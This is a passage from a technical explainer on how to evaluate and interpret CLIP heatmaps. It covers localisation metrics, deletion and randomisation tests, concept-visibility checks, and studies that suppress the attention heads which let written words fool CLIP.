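The example counts as a hit, and so would a map with one bright pixel on the dog's nose. Large and centred objects make the test easy. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the test as the "Pointing Game", reports that always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on VOC 2007. One attribution method in that paper scored lower, at 68.1%, with one of the networks. On a harder subset, where the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and another category is present, the centre point scores 42.6%. The rule for ties also matters, because accepting any of several equal maxima would give a blank map full marks.

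**The share of activation inside the mask** needs scores that are not negative:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in M} s_i}{\sum_i s_i} = \frac{1.8}{2.7} = 0.67$$

The share of a heatmap's brightness that falls inside the object is high when there is little brightness elsewhere, even if the map covers only part of the object. In one example, adding 0.5 to every patch lowers the share to 0.43, although the pattern is the same. Raw cosine similarities have a large common baseline, so the share is often close to the fraction of the image that the object covers. Setting low scores to zero can raise the share sharply.

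**The inside–outside gap** is the mean score inside the mask minus the mean score outside it, for example 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.47. A blank map gets zero whatever the object's size. Doubling all scores doubles the gap, so scores from different methods need a common scale before they are compared. Min–max scaling provides this, but it also stretches the tiny differences in a zebra heatmap when the image contains no zebra.

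Zhao and colleagues probably don't calculate pixel accuracy with the formula above. They report a pixel accuracy of just 2.8% for the raw attention map, but that map marks almost nothing, so the formula would count nearly all of the background as correct.

### One class, many classes or parts

In the simplest kind of test, such as ImageNet-Segmentation, the tester names an object in the picture, and the map has to separate that object from everything else. In segmentation tests on VOC, COCO-Stuff and ADE20K, the program compares the maps for all categories and labels each pixel with the highest-scoring category.

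A method can do well in one of these tests and badly in the other because they are sensitive to different errors. Adding 0.05 to the whole "dog" map leaves its AP unchanged, but in a many-class test it may cause grass to be labeled "dog". Adding 0.05 to every category's score at one lawn patch doesn't change the patch's label, but it creates a bright spot on the "dog" map that can lower its AP.

Scores for locating one known category are not comparable with segmentation scores, even on the same photographs. LeGrad's AP of 43.0 for small objects in VOC is numerically close to SC-CLIP's average of 42.4 mIoU over five segmentation datasets, but the first comes from ranking pixels for one known category and the second from choosing among up to 171 categories. Including a background category changes the task again, because the method must also decide where none of the names fits.

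Tests of parts and attributes check whether a map distinguishes one region of an object from the rest. PartImageNet outlines parts such as heads and tails, and CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, marks the positions of body parts and lists attributes such as colours. If a dog's tail covers 5% of the dog, a map for "tail" that outlines the whole dog perfectly has an IoU of 1 with the dog but only 0.05 with the tail. A good score against whole-object masks therefore doesn't show whether a map can locate a part.

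A heatmap can correctly show how strongly each patch indicates a class and still fail to outline the object. Choe and colleagues give an example in which the probability that a picture contains a duck is 0.9 for a patch that shows a duck's head, 0.4 for water and 0.3 for a duck's feet. Any threshold low enough to mark the feet also marks the water. They prove that a perfect threshold exists only if every part of the object indicates the class at least as strongly as every part of the background.

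The same problem occurs with CLIP. In one photograph from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP identifies a water ouzel, a small bird, by relying on the surrounding water. A map that correctly highlighted the water would get a poor localisation score.

### Objects smaller than a patch

The patch grid limits the IoU of any map that marks whole patches. An object of 8×8 pixels inside one 16×16 patch fills 64 of its 256 pixels, so marking the patch gives

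$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{64}{256} = 0.25$$

No other set of whole patches does better. If the object lies across the corner where four patches meet, marking all four is best, and the limit falls to 64/1,024 = 0.06.

For larger objects, the heatmaps lose accuracy along the edges. A 64-pixel square aligned with the grid can reach an IoU of 1, but if it is shifted by 8 pixels in both directions, the best whole-patch mask reaches only 0.68. Interpolation can produce a mask smaller than a patch, but it adds no measurements, so any improvement in IoU depends on luck.

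Some tests reduce the mask to the patch grid before comparing it with the map, which hides this limit and makes scores look higher. An object smaller than a patch may also disappear from the mask.

### Small targets in four datasets

The October 2026 comparison in *PCLM* uses 5,047 targets from VOC, COCO, ADE20K and Oxford-IIIT Pets. The target category is always present, and its instances together cover less than 5% of the picture. The score is average precision (AP), calculated for each picture and then averaged over pictures.

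The paper compares several text methods with its own method, which uses example pictures instead of text. For each category, PCLM takes five photographs with outlines and applies the direct readout to the patch tokens after layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/16. It averages the object patches into a vector $\mu_{\mathrm{fg}}$ and the background patches into a vector $\mu_{\mathrm{bg}}$. With $r_i$ scaled to length one, a patch in a new picture scores

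$$s_i = r_i \cdot (\mu_{\mathrm{fg}} - \mu_{\mathrm{bg}})$$

PCLM does this in nine overlapping windows, each half the picture's width and height, after enlarging them to 224 pixels. It then averages the maps where the windows overlap.

| AP on small targets | VOC | COCO | ADE20K | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text method, whole picture (LeGrad) | 43.0 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 81.8 |
| Best text method, nine windows | 50.8 | 36.1 | 30.6 | 86.3 |
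| PCLM, whole picture | 44.3 | 27.7 | 24.3 | 88.6 |
| PCLM, nine windows, object vector only | 36.2 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 84.9 |
| PCLM, nine windows | 64.0 | 41.7 | 36.9 | 97.0 |

With nine windows, CLIP Surgery is the best text method on VOC, COCO and ADE20K, and Grad-ECLIP is the best on Pets. On whole pictures, PCLM is slightly ahead of LeGrad on VOC, slightly behind it on COCO and ADE20K, and clearly ahead on Pets. PCLM has a large lead on the first three datasets only when it combines the windows with the background vector.

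Finer sampling explains much of the windows' benefit. For VOC targets that cover less than 1% of the picture, AP rises from 19.7 to 45.9. Encoding the original photograph once at 640×640 pixels takes about as long as encoding nine windows. It scores nearly as well on VOC (62.3), COCO (40.8) and ADE20K (35.3), and higher on Pets (98.4). The windows can also lower AP by removing context. For one chair at the edge of a VOC photograph, AP fell from 59.4 to 1.5 because a person's head and clothing scored higher than the chair.

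The comparison between text and pictures is uneven because PCLM's developers chose its layer and other settings on 220 labelled examples from the VOC training set, while the text methods kept fixed settings. Nobody tested a text vector with the same layer, windows and background vector, so the table doesn't show how much of PCLM's lead comes from the example pictures.

Min–max scaling also worked better after the windows were combined. Applying it to each window first cut PCLM's AP on VOC from 64.0 to 46.2.

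### A matching and a non-matching concept

EZPC, the method in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, makes its heatmaps from the final features of CLIP's ResNet-50 version, not from the layers of a vision transformer. The concept "a blue-gray body" should match CUB photographs of indigo buntings, and "a red face" should not.

| | "A blue-gray body" | "A red face" |
|---|---|---|
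| Pointing accuracy | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| Share of activation inside the bird | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| IoU, top 10% of the map | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| IoU, top 20% of the map | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The map has only 7×7 cells, so the top 10% is about five cells. The evaluation resizes the bird's mask to the same grid.

The two concepts clearly produce different maps, which a test using only matching text couldn't show. But the mask outlines the whole bird, so a map for "bird" might score as well as one for "a blue-gray body". The result therefore doesn't show that EZPC can locate the body within the bird.

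The low scores for "a red face" may also come from blank maps. EZPC sets negative scores to zero before it measures the map, and this concept's activation is close to zero. In a completely blank map, all cells tie for the maximum, and most software returns the first cell, in the top-left corner, which is rarely part of the bird. A near-zero pointing accuracy could therefore mean that the map was blank, as it should be, or that it was bright in the wrong place. Reporting the unscaled maximum for both concepts would distinguish these cases.

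With one species and two hand-picked concepts, the test is better evidence that EZPC can work than that it usually does.

### What the standard datasets leave out

**Absent concepts.** A many-class test includes absent categories, but they only have to score lower than the correct one. It doesn't check whether the query "zebra" alone gives an empty map when no zebra is present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* suggests a harder check. It compares CLIP's scores for a concept in three groups of pictures: a class with the concept visible, the same class with it not visible, and another class that never has it. For "tail", these could be foxes with visible tails, foxes with their tails out of the frame, and a class of tailless objects. The paper uses whole-image scores, but the same groups would suit heatmaps. If the "tail" map is just as bright when the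 tail is out of frame, it may be responding to the fox.

**Attributes.** On 60 COCO images, Zhao and colleagues found that a Grad-ECLIP map for a phrase closely resembled the sum of the maps for its words. The cosine similarity was 0.975 when the adjective fit the pictured object and 0.948 when it didn't. A map for "white horse" can therefore look normal when the only horse is brown. Multiplying the word maps, which would keep only places where both words match, matched the phrase map much less closely.

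On 50 synthetic scenes of simple shapes, the average cosine similarity between the map for an attribute word and the mask of the correct objects was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions. The correlations were below 0.05 even for colours, so these results are more useful for ranking the attributes than for judging the maps' accuracy.

**Relations.** A map for "a dog to the left of a sofa" can score well by highlighting both objects without representing which is on the left. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) compared photographs with their mirror images under the same caption. After correction for preferences unrelated to the caption, ten image–text encoders picked the right version 47% to 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A training-free readout of the grid of patch features scored 89% to 99%. The patches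 therefore keep the arrangement, but CLIP's usual score doesn't reflect it.

Part of the loss occurs in the text encoder. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) changes a colour or a spatial relation in a caption and tests whether the new word can be recovered from CLIP's text vector. The vector keeps 94% of the signal found in a simple list of the caption's words for colours, but only 19% for spatial relations. So a single concept vector for "left of" is a poor starting point for a heatmap. Making separate heatmaps for "dog" and "sofa" and comparing their positions is more promising.

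Most benchmarks merge all instances of a concept, such as three dogs in a picture, into one mask. In a pointing test, a map that highlights only one of the dogs still counts as a complete success. IoU may also stay high if the other two are small. COCO outlines each object separately, so a test could report the share of objects on which the map exceeds a threshold.

**Layers.** Papers usually report results from the layer that worked best for their method, so it is hard to tell whether a new readout is better or just uses a better layer. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* compared several layers of one convolutional network and found similar pointing accuracy in most of them, but its gradient baselines failed at the last layer. For CLIP, it would be useful to compare readouts at all 12 layers, using the same pictures, prompts and measure. Liu and colleagues' pointing results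 are a start, but they cover only the last four blocks.

### Controls for a sound test

To check whether the prompt affects the heatmap, the tester takes each dog photograph and scores the map for a random other category, such as "zebra", against the dog's outline. If the "dog" map points to the dog in 65% of pictures and the "zebra" map does so in 60%, the maps mostly find prominent objects, whatever the prompt.

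Heatmaps from random vectors can score much higher on average than random scores for each pixel. Suppose the dog covers 30% of the picture, all dog tokens are identical, and all grass tokens are identical. A random vector ranks the dog above the grass about half the time, for an AP of 1, and below it otherwise, for an AP of 0.3. The average is 0.65, while random scores for each pixel would get about 0.3. The difference comes from how well the encoder separates the two regions, not from the concept vector. A fair control uses many random vectors and reports the spread of their scores.

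A centre-only map is bright in the middle of every picture, whatever the content. In Choe and colleagues' tests, it scored 48.9 on ImageNet, 55.9 on CUB and 46.7 on OpenImages. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, scored 62.4, 70.8 and 60.5. A map can therefore achieve much of CAM's score without using the picture's content. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), randomly chosen settings did worse than the centre-only map on CUB in 66% of cases.

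Tests of relations also need a geometric baseline. *CREG* (Tan, Feng and Du, 2026) measured whether attribution maps for vision-language models line up with the direction in a spatial question. On each of three benchmarks, a baseline that used only the positions of the objects' bounding boxes had an error 28 to 34 degrees lower than that of the best attribution method.

Researchers should choose the layer, threshold and other settings on pictures outside the test set. If all 12 layers were equally good and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring one would still appear about 1.6 points better than average. Choe and colleagues compared methods for locating objects with image classifiers, tuning each on the same separate set of outlined images. Five newer methods averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM. Published results had seemed to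 show large improvements over CAM, but some papers had selected settings on their test images.

A heatmap method that needs those outlined images to choose its layer should also be compared with a model trained directly on them. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network this way, and it averaged 72.3 over the three datasets, while CAM averaged 64.5.

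## Does a bright region show what the model relies on?

A map that outlined the water ouzel exactly would have an IoU of 1, even if CLIP recognised the bird mainly by the water around it. Suppose the photograph's similarity to "water ouzel" is 0.28, and painting over the bird lowers it to 0.27, while painting over the water lowers it to 0.20. The map would show correctly where the bird is, but it wouldn't show that the score depended more on the water.

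Methods that alter the last block's attention can easily produce maps whose bright regions don't show what CLIP relies on, because the patch tokens they produce play no part in CLIP's score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) described the same problem for image classifiers and proposed testing maps against the model's own output.

### Removing and restoring pixels

In a **deletion test**, a program removes pixels from the picture, starting with those that are brightest on the heatmap, and records the probability of the class as it goes. If the map has found what the model relies on, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. An **insertion test** starts from a picture without detail and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. With $K$ equal steps and a probability of $p_k$ after step $k$, the area is

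$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Suppose the photograph has four equal parts. One shows the bird, two show water and one shows sky. The table gives invented probabilities for deleting these parts in two different orders.

| Order of removal | Intact | 1 part gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | All gone | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, water, water, sky | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.41 |
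| Water, water, bird, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.29 |

The map that starts with the water wins, although it would do badly against an outline of the bird.

The result also depends on what replaces the pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred picture, because an oval region of restored pixels on a plain canvas might look like a balloon.

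The main objection to these tests, which the balloon illustrates, is that masked pictures are unlike anything in the training data. The score may drop because masking removed information, or because it added grey areas with sharp edges. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) cites an argument that some maps do well in deletion tests mainly because they trigger such artefacts.

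*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes removing the top-ranked pixels from every training and test picture and training a new network on what is left. A drop in accuracy then means those pixels held information the others lacked. But *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that the retrained network is not the one under study, so the result may not hold for the original. Applying the method to CLIP would also require retraining it from scratch.

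A precaution that takes less compute is to repeat the deletion test with grey, noise and blur as the fill, each time comparing the region the map highlights with random regions of the same size and shape. If deleting the highlighted region always lowers the score more, artefacts are a less likely explanation for the drop.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the **parameter-randomisation test** in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They kept the image fixed, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. A map that barely changes can't be explaining what the network learned.

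Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed the test because its maps stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. Ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM passed. In maps that multiply each pixel's value by its gradient, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights, so someone who only looked at the pictures could have missed that the signs of the scores no longer agreed with the original.

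Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. If a map looks the same for one of these networks as for a network trained on the true labels, it doesn't depend on what distinguishes the classes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the pictures were specially built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps for a vision transformer changed greatly after randomisation, but a map that passes can still highlight the bird when the score comes from the water.

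With CLIP, the result of a randomization test depends on which weights are randomized. SCLIP's maps are nearly as good when the query and key matrices in the last block are random, so a test that randomized only those would make the maps look independent of the model. They still depend on the learned value matrices, which produce the match with text.

### Scores for concepts that are out of view

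A map of CLIP's evidence for "tail" can only be as reliable as the score it explains. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* tested such scores in October 2025. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture for concepts such as "tail" and "beak", then classifies it from those scores alone. The scores also serve as the explanation for the classification, so each should be high only when its concept is visible.

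The test covered ImageNet, CUB (bird photographs) and MonumAI (monuments labelled by architectural style), using the three groups of pictures described earlier. The scores below appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

| | MonumAI | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept visible | 18.16 | 15.58 | 19.35 |
| Same class, concept not visible | 18.09 | 15.61 | 19.18 |
| Another class, without the concept | 16.71 | 12.73 | 14.82 |
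| Comparisons in which "not visible" beat "visible" | 40% | 50% | 40% |

On MonumAI, CLIP's score for a concept differs about 20 times as much between classes as between pictures where the concept is visible and pictures where it is hidden. The score for "arch" therefore mostly reflects whether the building is of a kind that has arches. The comparison probably makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is, because pictures where the concept is hidden are more often close-ups, which tend to raise the score.

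The paper's method, CHILI, tries to separate evidence from the object and evidence from its context. It starts from the patch contributions of each attention head, arranged as a map $A_{l,h}$ for head $h$ in layer $l$. A 3×3 median filter $f_m$ removes isolated peaks, which often come from outlier tokens. CHILI then marks the patches that score above the map's average and measures how well they overlap with outlines of the concept in a set of training pictures. Each head gets the weight

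$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed setting. The two parts of the map are

$$A^{\text{object}} = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, f_m(A_{l,h}), \qquad A^{\text{context}} = \sum_{l,h} (1-w_{l,h})\, f_m(A_{l,h})$$

Suppose two heads have overlaps of 0.6 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 3$, their weights are 0.83 and 0.26. Suppose also that a dog patch contributes 0.10 through the first head and 0.03 through the second, while a grass patch contributes 0.02 and 0.10. Their totals are nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.12. After weighting, the dog patch gets 0.09 in the object part and the grass patch gets 0.04.

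On ImageNet objects, the object part of the map reached 60.2 mIoU, compared with 57.1 for the undivided map. On parts of objects, the scores were 47.7 and 46.2. These gains are modest, given that CHILI fitted its weights to outlines and the other methods in the comparison did not.

The object part was only slightly better at detecting whether a concept was visible. Its AUC was 0.587 on MonumAI, 0.596 on ImageNet and 0.533 on CUB, where guessing gives 0.5. Bottleneck classifiers that used the object part alone lost only 0.15 to 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. But they were newly trained without the context part, so this small loss doesn't show how much the original scores depended on context.

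CHILI also assigns weights to whole heads rather than to individual places in an image, so a head that usually responds to birds keeps its high weight in a photograph where it responds to water. By design, the object map also gives less weight to contributions that did raise CLIP's score. For the water ouzel, the object map would probably outline the bird better, but the context map would be closer to the reason for CLIP's answer.

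### Blocking whole regions

CHILI rearranges the terms of a finished computation. CCI, by Agarwal and colleagues, runs the encoder again without part of the picture. It groups the patch tokens into seven clusters of similar tokens, so that the bird might form one cluster and the water another. For each cluster, it sets the attention scores towards its patches to $-\infty$ before the softmax, in every head and layer, which gives them an attention weight of zero. If $s$ is the original image–text similarity and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, every patch in the cluster gets the brightness

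$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

This leaves the pixels alone, so it creates no grey areas or sharp edges. However, CLIP's training didn't include pictures with missing patches either.

The formula also has two weaknesses. If the dog's head and body are separate clusters and either is enough to recognise the dog, blocking one at a time changes the similarity little, so both look unimportant. Blocking a cluster can also raise the similarity, which counts as a negative drop and shrinks the sum that each drop is divided by. Drops of 0.05, 0.01 and −0.04 sum to only 0.02, so the weights become 2.5, 0.5 and −2.

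In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, CCI had the best deletion and insertion scores. On ImageNet, its insertion area was 0.418, compared with 0.384 for Grad-ECLIP (higher is better). On COCO, where the task was to find the right picture for a caption within the top five results, its deletion area was 0.106, compared with 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP (lower is better). Part of this lead may come from the shape of the maps. Deleting the areas highlighted in a CCI map removes a whole region at once, while deleting scattered bright spots leaves nearby detail that the model can still use to recognise the object.

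Agarwal and colleagues then used CCI to sort CLIP's mistakes by comparing the map for each wrong answer with an outline of the object. They called a mistake background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the object. Only 9.1% of ViT-B/16's mistakes on ImageNet were background-driven. In another 46.6%, the map was on the object, but the model confused similar classes, such as chimpanzee and siamang.

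They built a benchmark called COVAR to vary the background directly. An image editor placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, producing 33,000 pictures. Further changes, such as shrinking or rotating the object, brought the total to 396,000. New backgrounds alone lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, with drops of more than 50 points for some classes and almost none for others. The share of background-driven mistakes rose to 15.6%, and to 33.9% when the object was also smaller.

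A drop of 23.8 points seems large if so few of the mistakes are background-driven. One possible reason is that each map explains the incorrect answer CLIP gave. If CLIP labels a water ouzel in a kitchen as a different bird, the map for that answer may highlight the bird. The mistake then doesn't count as background-driven, even if CLIP would have been right with water in the background. The image editing may also have altered the objects. A count of mistakes also leaves out correct answers that depend on the background, as in the original water ouzel photograph.

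### A test that left one route open

CCI blocks every route from a region to the CLS token. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test on a vision transformer that left a route open. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), explains classifiers trained on ImageNet rather than CLIP itself, but CLIP supplies the maps used to name the concepts.

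LAD makes these maps by red-circle probing. To look for "pointy ears", it draws a thin red circle at one position, passes the whole picture through CLIP and compares the image vector with the text vector. It repeats this for every position on a 7×7 grid, and the 49 similarities form the map. The circle makes CLIP's image vector reflect the marked spot more strongly, while the rest of the picture stays visible. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) used the same maps to train a layer that predicts them from another network's features, so new pictures need no circles.

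Red-circle probing uses the one image vector that CLIP learned to match with text, so it avoids the problem of reading patch tokens. But it needs 49 runs per picture, or 196 for a 14×14 grid, and each run scores an altered picture. The map therefore shows how CLIP responds to a marked location, which may differ from what produced the unmarked picture's score.

LAD puts the classifier's features in a matrix $A$, with one row per position, and the red-circle similarities in a matrix $S$, with one column per phrase. It keeps $S$ fixed and looks for a matrix $W$ without negative entries such that

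$$A \approx S W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ links a phrase to a direction in the classifier's features. For a new picture, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the coefficients, which become the heatmaps. Its insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the top concepts are added back, and its deletion score measures how much the prediction worsens as they are removed. Higher is better for both scores, unlike in pixel deletion, where lower is better.

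| | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, a convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The transformer's heatmaps were also diffuse. The heatmap for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. The heatmaps were in the right place for only a few concepts defined by colour or texture, such as a banana's "yellow peel".

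Akash and colleagues conclude that the deletion score is not comparable with those of convolutional networks, for two reasons. First, LAD changes the patch tokens before the last block but keeps the original CLS token, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. The CLS token already contains information from the patches by then, so removing concepts from the patch tokens has little effect. Second, attention has already mixed information from the whole picture into every patch token.

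The untouched CLS token probably explains the high insertion score as well. If the token already contains the information needed for the prediction, almost any set of concepts would seem to restore it. Leaving the token untouched may matter less in CLIP, which relies more on its last few attention layers than transformers trained on ImageNet do.

The deletion score of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence about patch maps in general. The diffuse heatmaps are stronger evidence, but they come from one layer near the end of one classifier, where patch tokens often hold less local content. The factorisation may also be a poor fit for transformers. Benou and Riklin Raviv point out that earlier methods of this type rely on non-negative features, which convolutional networks have, whereas a transformer's tokens also contain negative numbers. CLIP's patch contributions, which follow the route to the CLS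 token, do locate objects. Akash and colleagues recommend this kind of approach for transformers, along with a deletion test that accounts for the CLS token.

Low deletion scores are more informative for convolutional networks, which have no CLS token. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD's maps mostly formed rings around the lesion, and the deletion score was 0.42, compared with 0.95 on photographs of the retina. The classifier could still use the inside of the lesion after LAD had removed the concepts on its border, so the bright ring was not what it mainly relied on.

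### A goose written on a cat

If someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the image as a goose. A "goose" map that highlights the lettering doesn't locate a goose, since there is none in the picture, but it may accurately show what the patch tokens contain and what raised the score. A map that left the lettering dark would not show what caused the mistake.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for the attention heads responsible in the last fifth of the layers of five OpenCLIP models. They added words at known positions to unlabelled photographs. In each head they chose random directions $u$ and computed how the head's output along $u$ depends on the attention score $e_j$ that the CLS token gives to patch $j$ before the softmax:

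$$F = \sum_j a_j \langle u, v_j\rangle, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_j} = a_j\big(\langle u, v_j\rangle - F\big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the value vector. Suppose one patch of lettering has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2 along $u$, and everything else has a value of 0. Then $F = 0.6$, and the lettering gets 0.3 × (2 − 0.6) = 0.42, while every other patch gets a negative result. A head counts as a text-reading head if its positive results fall on lettering unusually often.

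Liu, Ye and colleagues suppressed these heads by making the CLS token attend only to itself in them. The table shows the effect on ViT-B/16 for three sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Test set | Object named correctly | Written word chosen |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 56.3% → 68.7% | 30.8% → 12.6% |
| Disentangling | 52.2% → 88.3% | 44.4% → 11.7% |
| PAINT | 60.2% → 73.8% | 33.0% → 16.5% |

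All five models improved on every test set, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same team in November, found the heads in a different way, using a separate dictionary of features trained for each head. In most heads, the pictures that activate a feature look alike (all Siamese cats, for example), but in text-reading heads they often share only similar lettering. This measure largely agreed with the attention-based one.

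Suppressing the heads found this way raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 46.9 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1 point or less on average, but the drop reached 2.9 points in the largest model. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for the picture reduced that drop to 0.4 points, but also reduced the gain on pictures with misleading words. On the Disentangling set, for example, average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.8%.

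These interventions are strong evidence that a small group of late heads carries written words into CLIP's score. They don't confirm any particular "goose" heatmap, because they cut the heads off from all patches, not only the lettered ones. A direct test would block the lettered patches in every layer, as CCI does with clusters, and compare the effect with that of blocking the same number of patches elsewhere.

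### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim about a bright region | Evidence | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is here | Outlines drawn by people | Maps for absent concepts; a map that is always bright in the centre |
| The concept is encoded here | A readout that works on new pictures | Random vectors; pictures with the same surroundings but without the concept |
| The model uses what is here | A change in the score after an intervention | Removing other regions of the same size |

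A good control for the claim about encoding is to replace the word "Goose" on the cat with another word. If the patches still match "goose" just as well, the readout is responding to lettering in general.

To test whether the model uses the lettering, one can paint over those pixels in the image. Blocking the lettering's patches in the last block is a narrower test, because it measures only what the tokens at those positions still contribute at that stage.

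Masking a region also can't show which concept in it mattered. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* gives the example of "snake body" and "scaly texture", which cover nearly the same pixels. A relation between two objects may have no region of its own to mask. The paper therefore tests directions instead of regions. In CLIP, one could remove the "scaly texture" direction from the snake's patch tokens and compare the effect with removing random directions. If masking the snake lowers the score but removing that direction doesn't, CLIP relies on the region, but perhaps not on the scales.
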